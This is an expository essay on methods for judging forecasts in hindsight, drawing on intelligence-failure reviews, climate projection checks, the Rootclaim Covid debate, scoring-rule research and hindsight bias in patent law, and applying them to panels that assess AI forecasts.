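The American commission had a fuller account of the outcome and was much harsher. It called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments. The commission thought it was reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, since Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and had deceived inspectors. But this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to demand proof that Iraq didn't have weapons, and some treated evidence against their view as a sign that Iraq had hidden its weapons well.

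Both reviews examined a shipment of aluminium tubes, a case that shows what a reviewer can learn beyond the outcome. In 2001 American agencies discovered that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for rockets. The tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The CIA pointed out that all the agencies agreed the tubes could be used in centrifuges, but this didn't show what Iraq wanted them for.

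British officials considered the same possibility. Butler's committee thought they were right to do so and that their assessments properly reflected the doubts, although the public dossier failed to mention that the tubes would need substantial re-engineering. Britain and the United States both wrongly judged that Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons. Anyone who scored only that conclusion would give the two countries the same mark, even though the British had been more careful with the most important piece of evidence.

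### The best guess, held too confidently

Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the belief in Iraqi weapons was the most plausible reading of the evidence available before the war, but that analysts were far too sure of it. He had made much the same point about Iran, where he and Devlin found the analysts' faith in the Shah "far from unreasonable" even in retrospect. On this view, a reviewer has to ask separately whether the forecasters chose the best explanation and whether they gave it the right probability.

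A reasoning error can make an analyst too confident without changing her best guess. Suppose she is 60 percent sure that Iraq has biological weapons. She then receives a report that is twice as likely to appear if Iraq has them as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to 3 to 1, so she should now be 75 percent sure. If the same informant's story reaches her in five separate reports and she counts each as new evidence, the odds rise to 48 to 1, and she will be 98 percent sure. But the repeats add no new evidence, so she should still be only 75 percent sure.

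Something similar happened in 2002, when nearly everything American agencies had been told about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission criticised the president's daily briefs because frequent items on the same subject seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from one source. If soldiers had found the laboratories, a forecaster who had put the probability that they existed at 98 percent would have received a better Brier score than one who had put it at 75 percent, and nobody would have noticed the double counting.

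Jervis's view of Iraq has critics. One argued, in an exchange with him in The New York Review of Books, that the error was so large, and so close to what the White House wanted, that outsiders hardly needed the internal documents to explain it. The critic also denied that governments opposed to the war, such as Germany's, had shared the American view, and noted that Germany had warned the CIA about Curveball's old reports.

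The German warning seems to be better evidence that the Americans were overconfident than that their best guess was unreasonable, since an analyst could reject Curveball's reports and still suspect that Iraq had weapons. The charge of political pressure is harder to dismiss. Neither Iraq review found evidence that anyone had distorted the intelligence to suit policy, but each reported to the head of a government that had gone to war. The American commission also relied partly on analysts' assurances that pressure hadn't affected their judgments. Devlin and Jervis recognised in 1979 that analysts might not notice a subtle influence. They suggested looking for one by comparing the estimates with those of people or governments who wanted a different policy.

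Reviewers also need a standard of good reasoning, and the usual standards may not be very good. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the profession's standards come largely from influential insiders and that hardly anyone has tested them. They suspect that some recommended practices make analysis worse. Reviewers may also disagree. According to the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Marcoci and colleagues asked people to grade intelligence reports by the official American standards and found that a single grader was unreliable and at least three were needed.

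### Checking 1,514 forecasts against events

The alternative is to ignore the reasoning and count how often forecasts come true. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, say that most intelligence organisations don't do this and so don't know how accurate their forecasts are.

Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which briefs the country's leaders, is an exception. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from about six years of the secretariat's reports with what happened. Barnes had worked at the secretariat, and the forecasts came from two teams covering the Middle East and Africa (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*).

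The forecasts had to include a probability. In one example, which Mandel gave in Policy Options with the names removed, analysts judged it "very unlikely" (a one-in-ten chance) that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

Mandel and Barnes looked at two aspects of accuracy, calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, about 90 percent of the events that analysts call 90 percent likely happen. They discriminate well if analysts give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster who always gives the long-run average is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all.

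The Canadian forecasts did very well on both. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and all analysts did better on easier questions. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policy. If they called events 80 percent likely, for instance, more than 80 percent of those events would tend to happen.

Reviewers found the opposite fault in the American work on Iraq. The choice of cases probably explains some of the contrast, though the two countries' analysts may also differ. Governments order reviews after disasters, and a disaster that analysts failed to foresee will usually look like overconfidence. Mandel and Barnes included ordinary forecasts that nobody would have thought to investigate. Devlin and Jervis warned that reviewing only missed dangers could wrongly suggest that analysts are always too complacent.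 They wanted the CIA to study its false alarms and successes too.

Outcome scores also have gaps, because they cover only forecasts that can be turned into numbers. For a follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) collected 3,622 forecasts but could quantify only 2,013. Those were again well calibrated and underconfident. The remaining 44 percent, which could not be scored, might have been better or worse.

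An agency with an excellent average score can also have missed an event as important as the Iranian revolution. Suppose one of the 1,514 Canadian forecasts had given a ruler a 5 percent chance of losing power, and a revolution had then removed him. That forecast would have a Brier score of 0.9025, but it would raise the average by only about 0.0006.

Organisers can use outcome scores to test the people who review reasoning. They could ask reviewers to grade the reasoning behind several hundred short-term forecasts before the questions resolve, then check whether the forecasts with better grades were more accurate. If they weren't, there would be little reason to trust the same reviewers with a question about 2060.

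### How climate scientists separate two kinds of error

Climate projections offer a way to test part of a forecaster's reasoning without relying on a reviewer's opinion. A climate model calculates how much the planet will warm in response to influences such as greenhouse gases, air pollution and volcanic eruptions. Scientists measure the combined strength of these influences, called the forcing, in watts per square metre. To project future temperatures, they have to guess the future forcing, which depends on how much fuel people burn and what treaties governments sign. A model of the atmosphere can't predict those things.

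Hausfather and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. They first compared the projected rate of warming with the rate observed after publication. Ten projections were consistent with the observations.

They then compared the warming per unit of forcing. Suppose a model projected 0.75°C of warming because its makers expected the forcing to rise by 1.5 watts per square metre, but the forcing rose by 1 watt and the planet warmed by 0.5°C. The projection was 50 percent too high, although both the model and the real climate warmed by 0.5°C per watt. The physics was therefore right, and the whole error came from the guess about emissions.

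Hausfather and colleagues expressed this ratio as the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause by the time the doubling was complete. A doubling adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the model in the example implies 0.5 × 3.7, or about 1.9°C. On this second test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known projection that did better on this test than on the first was the middle scenario that James Hansen of NASA published in 1988. It projected too much warming, largely because it assumed that methane and chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that governments were then agreeing to phase out, would increase faster than they did.

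The improvement from ten to 14 may slightly overstate the models' accuracy. Scientists are less certain about past forcing, especially the effect of air pollution, than about past temperatures. Dividing by an uncertain number widens the range of results that count as consistent, which makes it easier for a mediocre model to pass. The test also assumes that warming is roughly proportional to forcing, which is reasonable over a few decades. Even so, this test is the more useful one for anyone deciding whether to trust the same physics for the next 50 years.

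A projection can also be right overall while its parts are wrong. *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era* (Törnqvist and colleagues, 2025) reviews a mid-1990s report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The report's middle projection was that the sea would rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and it rose by about 9.

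That is a remarkable result for models built before satellites had measured sea level for long. But the report underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Its total was only about 1 centimetre too low, so its other components must together have been about 1 centimetre too high, partly offsetting the error. These errors may not keep offsetting each other, because the ice sheets could contribute much more in the future. Someone who looked only at the total would trust the old method too much.

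### What an AI panel could copy

The intelligence reviewers could judge reasoning because agencies keep their papers. Most people who forecast AI progress publish only a number and perhaps a few paragraphs of explanation, so organisers who want a panel to review forecasts in 2045 should ask forecasters to deposit their calculations, their main sources and the evidence they considered but rejected, with a date on each. Butler's list of rejected reports is especially worth imitating, because a forecaster's final essay will rarely mention rejected evidence.

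But people who know that a panel will read their notes may write them to look good, with a paragraph on every conceivable objection. The intelligence files were probably more candid because few of the people who wrote them expected an official inquiry. Organisers could reduce the problem by collecting papers as forecasters work, rather than asking for a justification at the end.

The panel could then give separate findings on the evidence and the inference. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 predicts that AI agents will run most of a company's accounts by 2029, relying on a benchmark that is later found to have leaked into the models' training data. If she could not have known about the leak, her evidence was bad but her inference may have been sound. If critics had already reported the leak and she ignored them, she was at fault. A third finding could cover how she presented the forecast, since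 a careful estimate can lose its caveats in a press release, as Britain's estimate did in the dossier.

Reviewers should also look for beliefs that would survive almost any evidence. Many optimistic forecasts about AI assume that companies or governments will slow down if the technology becomes dangerous enough. This assumption closely resembles the CIA's belief that the Shah would use force if things became serious. Continued racing doesn't prove that companies won't stop later, and a forecaster may even take it as a sign that the danger is still small. The assumption could be correct, but a panel should ask whether the forecaster noticed how late any contrary evidence would come and lowered her confidence accordingly.

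Conditional scoring is the most promising idea to borrow from climate science. A forecast of AI capabilities usually combines a guess about how much computing power developers will use with a theory of what they can achieve with it. Suppose a forecaster expects computing power to grow fourfold each year for four years, or 256-fold in total. She believes the length of the tasks AI can complete is proportional to computing power raised to the exponent 0.75, so she predicts a 64-fold increase in task length. But computing power grows only 2.5-fold a year, or 39-fold in total, and task length grows 16-fold.

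Her headline forecast was four times too high. But given the computing power that developers actually used, her theory implies about a 16-fold increase (39 to the power 0.75). A panel should score her badly on investment and very well on the link between computing power and capabilities. Someone who predicted the right task length by expecting too little computing power and too much progress from it would score badly on both.

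To allow this, forecasters have to state the relationship in advance, for example as a formula or as separate forecasts for two, three and four times as much computing power each year. Otherwise nearly anyone whose forecast failed could claim afterwards that it depended on a condition that wasn't met. The charter should also specify who will measure the computing power, because companies may not disclose it.

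The method will work less well for AI than for climate. Over a few decades, global temperature has little effect on how much carbon people emit, so a modeller's overestimate of warming doesn't cause emissions to fall. Investment in AI, however, depends on results. If models disappoint, investors will pay for fewer chips, and a forecaster who was too optimistic about capabilities could blame the lack of computing power. A panel should therefore look at when the spending fell. The forecaster deserves the adjustment if spending fell because a war cut off the supply of chips, but if it fell after two years of disappointing models, her theory probably contributed to the forecast's error.

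Unlike the physics of carbon dioxide, the link between computing power and capabilities can also change, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. A forecaster who says nothing about efficiency has left out a large part of her theory. She should forecast it separately, so that the panel can tell whether her whole theory was right or its errors happened to cancel, as they did in the old sea-level projections.

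## Should the panel judge the event or the probability that was justified?

Suppose that in 2026 two forecasters estimate the chance that an AI system will cause a blackout affecting ten million people before 2040. One says 5 percent and the other says 20 percent. In 2039 there is a blackout of that size. The grid operator was using AI agents, and engineers disagree about whether the agents or a faulty relay caused it.

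A panel that meets in 2041 could rule yes or no on whether the agents were to blame, give a 60 percent chance that they were, or find that a competent forecaster in 2026 could have defended a figure of about 5 percent. These answers don't contradict one another, but they would lead to different scores. If the charter only instructs the panel to "judge the forecast", the panelists have to choose which kind of answer to give.

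### What each task is good for

Ruling on the event makes sense when a bet or contract depends on the answer. It is the easiest task for panelists, because they only have to compare the facts with the criteria and don't have to imagine what people knew in 2026. It also gives them little chance to reward forecasters they agree with. It suits milestones that leave plenty of evidence, such as the month when AI began to do most software engineering, especially if organisers ask enough similar questions for luck to average out.

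Estimating the probability that the event happened suits disputes about hidden causes, because readers can't tell from a yes-or-no ruling whether the panel thought the event 51 percent or 99 percent likely. Rees and Pinker's bet on a biological disaster needed such an estimate, as would a question about whether a company had secretly trained a dangerous system by a certain date.

Organisers can score forecasts with such an estimate by averaging the two possible Brier scores, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 60 percent chance that the agents caused the blackout, the forecaster who said 5 percent gets 0.6 × 0.9025 + 0.4 × 0.0025, or about 0.54. The one who said 20 percent gets a better (lower) score of 0.40. But this method accounts only for doubt about what happened. If 5 percent was the right figure in 2026, the forecaster who gave it still gets the worse score through bad luck.

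Estimating the justified probability is the only one of the three tasks meant to remove that luck. It suits rare dangers and one-off questions, above all when nothing happened and the outcome favours whoever was least worried. It is also the hardest task, and a panel's mistakes are hardest to detect there. The reviewers of the Iran and Iraq intelligence attempted something close to it but didn't put a number on what the analysts should have believed.

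### The Rootclaim debate

The best-known attempt to judge a probability on today's evidence concerns the origin of Covid-19. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim to answer disputed questions with Bayes' rule. Its analysts start with the odds of one explanation against another and multiply them by a factor for each piece of evidence. Rootclaim offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, including that the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who had researched the subject in his own time, took the bet and argued that the virus had jumped from animals to people.

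The two sides agreed on two judges. Will van Treuren is a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work, which included three long sessions of argument and questions.

The judges' main task was simpler than estimating a probability. Under Rootclaim's current rules, each of the two judges writes down which hypothesis is more likely, without consulting the other. If they agree, the winner takes the stakes, less expenses. If they disagree, the two sides split the money. The judges in the Covid debate could also declare a draw, but both decided in favor of a natural origin, and Miller won.

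Both judges added a calculation to their written decisions. The table compares their main factors with Rootclaim's. Numbers above 1 favour a leak, and those below 1 favour a natural origin. The insertion is a short stretch of genetic code that helps the virus infect human airways.

| | Stansifer | Van Treuren | Rootclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds, if the laboratory was working on the virus | 128 | 165 | 80 |
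| First known cases were at a seafood market | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Doubt that the laboratory had a suitable virus to start from | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Unusual form of the insertion | 1 | 0.017 | 0.25 |
| Everything else combined | 0.024 | 125 | 107 |
| Final odds | 1,302 to 1 for natural | 285 to 1 for natural | 533 to 1 for a leak |

The judges' final odds imply a chance of a leak of about 0.08 percent for Stansifer and 0.35 percent for van Treuren. The judges reached these similar-looking figures in very different ways. Van Treuren thought it very unlikely that the laboratory had a suitable virus, while Stansifer assumed an even chance of this in his calculation. Stansifer later said he thought it was less likely than that, but hadn't needed to estimate how likely to reach his answer.

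The market made the biggest difference. Miller argued that a leaked virus had about a 1-in-10,000 chance of first appearing there. Rootclaim replied that a crowded, badly ventilated market was a likely place for an early cluster wherever the virus came from. If the judges had used Rootclaim's factor for the market and kept the rest of their numbers, they would have disagreed about the winner, with Stansifer putting the chance of a leak at 43 percent and van Treuren at 64 percent.

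Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complained that the judges had averaged the two sides' numbers when they couldn't decide between them. Rootclaim had avoided extreme figures to allow for its own possible mistakes, so averaging would favour the less cautious side. This is a reasonable worry about any panel that hears from advocates, but it doesn't fit the judges' figures for the market. The geometric mean of Miller's 1 in 10,000 and Rootclaim's 1 in 2 is about 1 in 140. The judges' factors were 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000, so Miller seems to have mostly persuaded them.

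The judges also said they didn't base their decisions mainly on the calculations. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words on the evidence before he reached the arithmetic, which he doubted was an appropriate way to get a probability. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis of the origins of covid?* (2025) raises the same doubt about using Bayesian methods for this kind of problem, though its author had not examined the biological details.

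Other people who studied the question gave very different probabilities. A group of forecasters with strong track records put the chance of a leak at about 25 percent. Rootclaim still puts it at 94 percent and thinks the judges chose the less likely hypothesis. At the other extreme, the factors Miller presented multiply to about 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for a natural origin, but he didn't mean those odds seriously, according to *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*.

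Some of this spread comes from differences in how much people trust their own analysis. Suppose a judge calculates a 0.08 percent chance of a leak but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the calculation is worthless, in which case he would put the chance of a leak at 50 percent. He should then report about 2.6 percent, more than 30 times his calculated figure. A charter that asks for a probability should therefore tell panelists to include the chance that they have misunderstood the case.

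The debate settled the bet well because the bet needed only a winner. It gives much less reason to trust a panel's exact number. Rootclaim's current rules put most of the argument in writing, so quick recall matters less. Judges are not supposed to check sources themselves, so each side has to catch the other's errors. That could fail badly if one side is much better prepared.

### Trading luck for bias

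A justified probability would be worth having if scoring against it were more accurate than scoring against events. To see when it would be, let q be the true chance of an event and p a forecast. As before, the forecaster's expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The squared gap (p − q)² measures how far her forecast was from the true chance. The remainder, q(1 − q), reflects how unpredictable the event was and is the same for every forecaster. In *Evaluating probability forecasts*, Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) argue for comparing forecasters by their distance from the true probabilities. Nobody can observe those probabilities, so they show how to estimate the difference between two forecasters from outcomes, with a margin of error.

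If the true chance of the blackout was 0.05, the forecasts of 0.05 and 0.20 have expected Brier scores of 0.0475 and 0.07, a difference of 0.0225. On one question, the better forecaster wins by 0.0375 if the event doesn't happen and loses by 0.2625 if it does. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.30 × √0.0475, or about 0.065, which is nearly three times the expected difference. Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by √n, so the expected difference reaches two standard errors after about 34 questions like this. The better forecaster would then be ahead about 97 percent of the time.

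Judging by a single outcome would also put the better forecaster ahead 95 percent of the time, because the event usually doesn't happen, but in those same cases someone who had said zero would have beaten both forecasters.

Real forecasters often differ by less than 15 points, so organisers usually need more questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise anyone looking for the best forecasters to ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months. The outcomes of AI questions may also share a cause, such as a sudden advance in capabilities, in which case they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. In the example, if the average correlation between outcomes is more than about 0.03, no number of questions will separate the two forecasters by two standard errors.

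A panel could avoid the wait by estimating q as r and scoring each forecaster (p − r)². If it correctly estimates 0.05, the two forecasters score 0 and 0.0225, and it ranks them correctly after one question. But if it estimates 0.15, they score 0.01 and 0.0025, and the worse forecaster wins. The ranking reverses once r passes 0.125, halfway between the two forecasts.

Asking more questions wouldn't correct this bias. If the panel says 15 percent every time, asking 34 questions only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Forecasters would also learn to exploit the bias. Their best answer under this rule is the figure they expect the panel to give, so a forecaster who believes 5 percent but knows that the panel usually answers ten points too high should say 15 percent. Token holders are similarly tempted to vote with the expected majority.

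Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) prove in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* that scoring against an estimate in this way rewards honesty only if the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true chance on average. Outcomes are unbiased but extremely noisy estimates. If an event has a true chance of 5 percent, its outcome counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the average over many such events is 0.05. A panel's estimate is likely to be steadier but biased. The panel also needs to be fairly consistent, because an estimate that is right only on average could still be 0.15 in a particular case.

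Witkowski and colleagues tested a version of this trade-off on geopolitical questions. They had no panel, so they estimated each probability by averaging the forecasts and pushing the average towards 0 or 1. They compared 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. With four questions or fewer, scoring forecasters against these estimates was slightly better at identifying the better forecaster than scoring them against outcomes. With 30 questions, scoring against outcomes identified the better forecaster about 82 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent for the estimates.

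This pattern would be expected if the estimates are less noisy than outcomes but somewhat biased. It suggests that organisers should score against outcomes when they have dozens, and consider an estimate when they have only a few. But a panel that meets decades later will have different biases from a crowd of forecasters at the time, so outcomes could become the better choice at far fewer or far more than five questions.

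Organisers could correct a panel's bias if they knew how large the bias was. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a method called surrogate scoring, which builds a stand-in for the outcome from people's forecasts, estimates how often that stand-in is wrong, and adjusts the scores to account for the errors. A panel judging what probability of an AI catastrophe was justified would be much harder to correct, because there is no set of similar catastrophes from which to learn the panel's error rate.

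### When reasonable people start in different places

The derivation assumes that q is a fixed number the panel can find. Critics can object that no such number exists, because reasonable people bring different assumptions to the same evidence. Suppose that, before looking at the details, one forecaster gives the blackout a 1 percent chance because AI has never caused one. Another starts at 5 percent because other new technologies have caused large accidents. Both then read the same reports and agree that this evidence is five times as likely if a blackout is coming as if one is not. By Bayes' rule, the first forecaster should now say about 5 percent and the second about 21 percent. These are almost exactly the two forecasts in the example, and neither forecaster has made a mistake.

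The Covid debate shows how hard it is to separate assumptions from evidence. In the table, both judges start with odds more favourable to a leak than Rootclaim's, so their disagreement with Rootclaim seems to be about the evidence. But the starting odds could equally include doubts about whether the laboratory had a suitable virus, planned such experiments and could carry them out. Rootclaim would then start at 16 to 1 for a leak, Stansifer at about 2.6 to 1 against and van Treuren at 12 to 1 against. The final odds would be the same, but the disagreement would seem to be about assumptions.

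A panel can respond by publishing a range. If it thinks starting points of 1 and 5 percent were both defensible, it can say that any forecast from 5 to 21 percent was justified. It couldn't then say whether 5 or 20 percent was the better forecast, but it could still criticise a forecaster who said 60 percent. Organisers could penalise her by the distance to the nearest end of the range, which is 39 points, and give no penalty to anyone inside it.

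It would be a mistake, though, to let panelists choose any width, because nobody will object to a range from 1 to 90 percent and it can hardly be wrong. The charter could require the panel to name the assumption behind each end of the range and show how the evidence moves it. A reader who rejects the 5 percent starting point could then ignore the top of the range.

The objection is strongest for the questions that most need a panel. Past data leave little room for different starting points on the failure rate of a well-studied machine, but much more on human extinction from AI. The range of justifiable probabilities for extinction might include both 0.3 and 23 percent, the example forecasts from the adversarial collaboration. The panel could still judge whether each forecaster had reasoned consistently from her own assumptions, but it couldn't determine whose estimate was right.

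### Accountability for reasoning and for results

Managers face a similar choice between judging employees on how they work and judging them on what they achieve. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe "accountability ping-pong", in which critics blame agencies for missing a threat and then for raising false alarms, even when nobody could have predicted the outcome. Judging analysts on their reasoning protects them from such blame, but it can also encourage them to follow approved procedures whether or not these work.

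Which standard people prefer may depend on whom they are judging. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* notes that partisans tend to want people they distrust judged by results alone, and people they trust judged by a standard that allows for bad luck. Critics of AI companies may therefore demand that the companies' forecasters be scored on outcomes and their own be reviewed more leniently. Organisers should choose the standard before they know whose forecasts look bad.

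Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested the two standards directly in a ten-month tournament, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. They trained 1,850 forecasters in the same methods and told each one, at random, that they would be judged on their accuracy, their reasoning or both equally. Half of the reasoning score came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained raters, who graded written explanations without seeing the forecast or knowing who had made it.

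Chang and colleagues then averaged the forecasts in each group. On the Brier scale used here, which halves their figures, the averaged forecasts scored 0.139 for the group judged on accuracy, 0.165 for the group judged on reasoning and 0.149 for the group judged on both. The gap between the accuracy and reasoning groups grew during the tournament. The differences were smaller among individuals, and those judged on both did about as well as those judged only on accuracy.

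Judging people on their reasoning produced more persuasive explanations. Raters changed their own forecasts after reading 10.6 percent of the explanations from the group judged on reasoning, compared with 8.2 percent from the group judged on accuracy. The changed forecasts improved by about the same amount whichever group the explanation came from.

These results count against replacing outcome scores with grades for reasoning when outcomes are available. They are weaker evidence about questions that resolve in 2060, because the tournament's forecasters learned the results of their questions about three times a month and could find out which methods worked. Nobody forecasting an AI catastrophe gets such feedback. A panel that estimates a justified probability also has a different task from the raters, since it judges the forecaster's number rather than how well the forecaster explained it.

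A mixed system looks best for AI. Organisers can score forecasters on the outcomes of short-term questions and ask a panel to judge their long-term forecasts. The short-term scores would show who tends to be accurate, and expecting a panel would encourage forecasters to write explanations that are still usable in 2045.

### Testing panels on hidden outcomes

Organisers can test now whether panels can estimate justified probabilities well enough. They could choose several hundred questions that resolved a few years ago and whose answers few people remember, then give a panel only the evidence from before each question opened. The panelists would estimate the probability that was justified then, without learning what happened.

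The organisers could then check calibration. If the panel said 15 percent for events whose true chance was 5 percent, the organisers would need about 50 independent questions to detect the error at two standard errors. If the panel said 10 percent, they would need nearly 150.

The panel's estimates need discrimination as well as calibration, so the organisers should also rank forecasters by how close their forecasts are to the panel's estimates, then check whether the top-ranked forecasters do better on the outcomes of a separate set of questions. They could use Witkowski and colleagues' method, with the panel's estimates in place of the crowd's. If the panel's estimates on ten questions identified the better forecaster as often as the outcomes of 30 questions did, that would be a strong argument for using the panel when outcomes are scarce.

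Many of the test questions should be about AI, since a panel that does well on elections may know little about how quickly software improves. Many should also be about unlikely events, because an error of ten points matters far more at 5 percent than at 50. If panels fail on questions with known answers, organisers should let panels rule only on events and accept that some forecasts about 2100 will never get a fair score.

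## Reconstructing what could have been known at the time

A panel judging a 2026 forecast in 2045 has to work out what a competent forecaster could have known in 2026. Optimists think later judges can do this with the right procedure. Courts attempt it whenever they decide whether someone was negligent or an invention deserved a patent. Sceptics think knowing the outcome spoils the attempt. Gregory Mandel (2016), in *A Nonobvious Comparison*, concludes from psychological research that people are "cognitively incapable of ignoring what they have learned". He is a law professor, not the Mandel who scored Canadian intelligence forecasts.

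The law-review essay *Hindsight Evidence* argues that judges can sometimes use the outcome, because a bad result can be a sign of a bad decision. For example, suppose a panelist can't tell from the documents whether the justified probability of a blackout was 5 or 20 percent, and thinks the two equally likely. Her average is 12.5 percent. By Bayes' rule, it rises to 17 percent if she learns that the blackout happened and falls to about 12 percent if she learns that it didn't. Both updates are correct, but they would make the forecaster's score depend partly on luck, so a panel with this task should exclude the outcome as far as it can.

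### What the charter has to define

The cut-off date is normally the day of the forecast. But someone may write a document in March and release it in June, so the charter should specify whether evidence counts from the day it was created or the day it became public. It should also specify whether private evidence counts at all.

The hardest choice is whether to judge a forecaster by what she knew or by what a diligent forecaster could have found. The first standard is more lenient, but it rewards people for not looking. The definition of a justified probability refers to a competent forecaster, which implies the second standard, but it doesn't specify how much research that forecaster would have done. A month of research would turn up reports that an afternoon would miss. A charter could specify how much research to assume, such as two weeks' work with public sources and ten interviews.

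### Obviousness in patent law

Patent law has the most developed version of this test. Under the American Patent Act, nobody can patent an invention that would have been obvious, before the filing date, "to a person having ordinary skill in the art", meaning a hypothetical practitioner in the invention's technical field. Since the Supreme Court's 1966 decision in *Graham v. John Deere*, courts have first established the prior art (what people in the field already knew), how the invention differs from it, and how much skill was ordinary, and then decided whether the invention was obvious. A panel could work in the same order, establishing what the evidence was and what a competent forecaster would have concluded from it before anyone names a probability.

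The last step is still vague because, as Mandel points out, neither Congress nor the courts have ever defined "obvious". A charter that refers to a "competent" forecaster has the same problem, and worked examples would help.

It is also hard to imagine the skilled person's state of mind. In one experiment that Mandel describes, people tapped the rhythms of well-known tunes and predicted that listeners would recognise half of them, but the listeners recognised only 3 percent. The tappers knew which tune they were tapping and couldn't imagine not knowing. A panelist who knows which AI technique succeeded will have similar trouble when she reads the earlier evidence. Expertise may not help much. Mandel's comparison of patent decisions didn't support the idea that technically trained judges are better at taking the skilled person's view, though there were hints that they might be slightly less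 affected by hindsight.

Courts have worried about hindsight for more than a century. In *Graham*, the Supreme Court repeated an earlier warning to "guard against slipping into use of hindsight", but Lunney and Johnson (2012) show in *Not So Obvious After All* that it ignored the warning in the same opinion. The inventor had rearranged the parts of a plough so that it worked better, and at the time nobody knew all the reasons why. During the lawsuit, his lawyer suggested that the new layout let the shaft flex along its full length. The Court reasoned that any skilled person who knew that free flexing was useful would have seen at once how to arrange the parts, but the Court had learned that it was useful from the invention itself.

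Patent law also deliberately admits some later facts, such as whether an invention sold well or rivals copied it. Judges may consider others' earlier failures to find the invention too. In 1897 a federal court upheld a patent on a sewing-machine improvement that looked very simple by then, partly because the industry's mechanics had missed it for 20 years. Earlier failures are more useful to an AI panel than later facts because they show what people did before the date in question. The panel's equivalent is a collection of dated forecasts by other competent people. If twenty of them put the probability of an event between 5 and 30 percent, panelists would need a very good reason to call a forecast of 80 percent justified.

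### Whether warnings help

Mandel tested the effect of hindsight on mock jurors. He gave them the background to an invention, adapted from a real patent dispute, including the prior art and the problem the inventor was trying to solve. One group judged whether a solution would have been obvious. The other group read the same text plus a sentence revealing the invention. For a baseball training product, 34 percent of the first group and 71 percent of the second thought a solution would have been obvious. For a fishing lure, the figures were 23 and 54 percent.

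Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, reports that instructions did not lessen hindsight bias, whether they explicitly warned about it, set out the steps from *Graham*, or required some earlier suggestion to combine known ideas.

The effect may not be the same size for forecasts. Jurors who saw the invention learned something relevant, which was how simple it was, while the others had to judge a solution they hadn't seen. Lunney and Johnson argue that an inventor's discovery isn't really hindsight, because it dates from the moment of invention. A panelist who learns that an event happened learns only a later fact, so her bias would be harder to excuse than the jurors', though it could be smaller.

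Conklin (2023), in *I Knew It All Along*, found that a warning significantly reduced hindsight bias when people received it before the evidence. People may find it easier to resist a bias while forming an opinion than to correct the opinion afterwards. A warning is easy to add, so a charter should put one at the front of the file, but organisers shouldn't rely on it.

*The Road Not Taken* proposes that people who know which technical path succeeded find it hard to see why anyone would have preferred another, and that this risk is greater when inventors move into less familiar technology. Panelists on AI questions should therefore read arguments for approaches that later failed, written at the time by people who believed in them.

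### Files made at the time of the forecast

The safest way to keep later knowledge out of an evidence file is to finish the file before that knowledge exists. Organisers can copy the documents on the day of the forecast, store the copies securely, and publish their digital fingerprint so that anyone can detect a later change.

Reconstructing the file years later is much harder. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows this with ordinary web searches. A search for "jan 6", limited to results from before 2020, returned one page that had the wrong date and contained later information. Another result explained how the Electoral College works, which became relevant to that search only after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to results from before December 2018, prominently featured the city's virology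 institute.

Website owners update pages without changing the date and add sidebars with current news. Even if every date is right, a search engine may rank old pages by what people now consider important. Published numbers also change. In 2002 the energy company Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer report the original figures. A panel that looked up Enron's profits today could blame an analyst in 2000 for ignoring numbers she had never seen.

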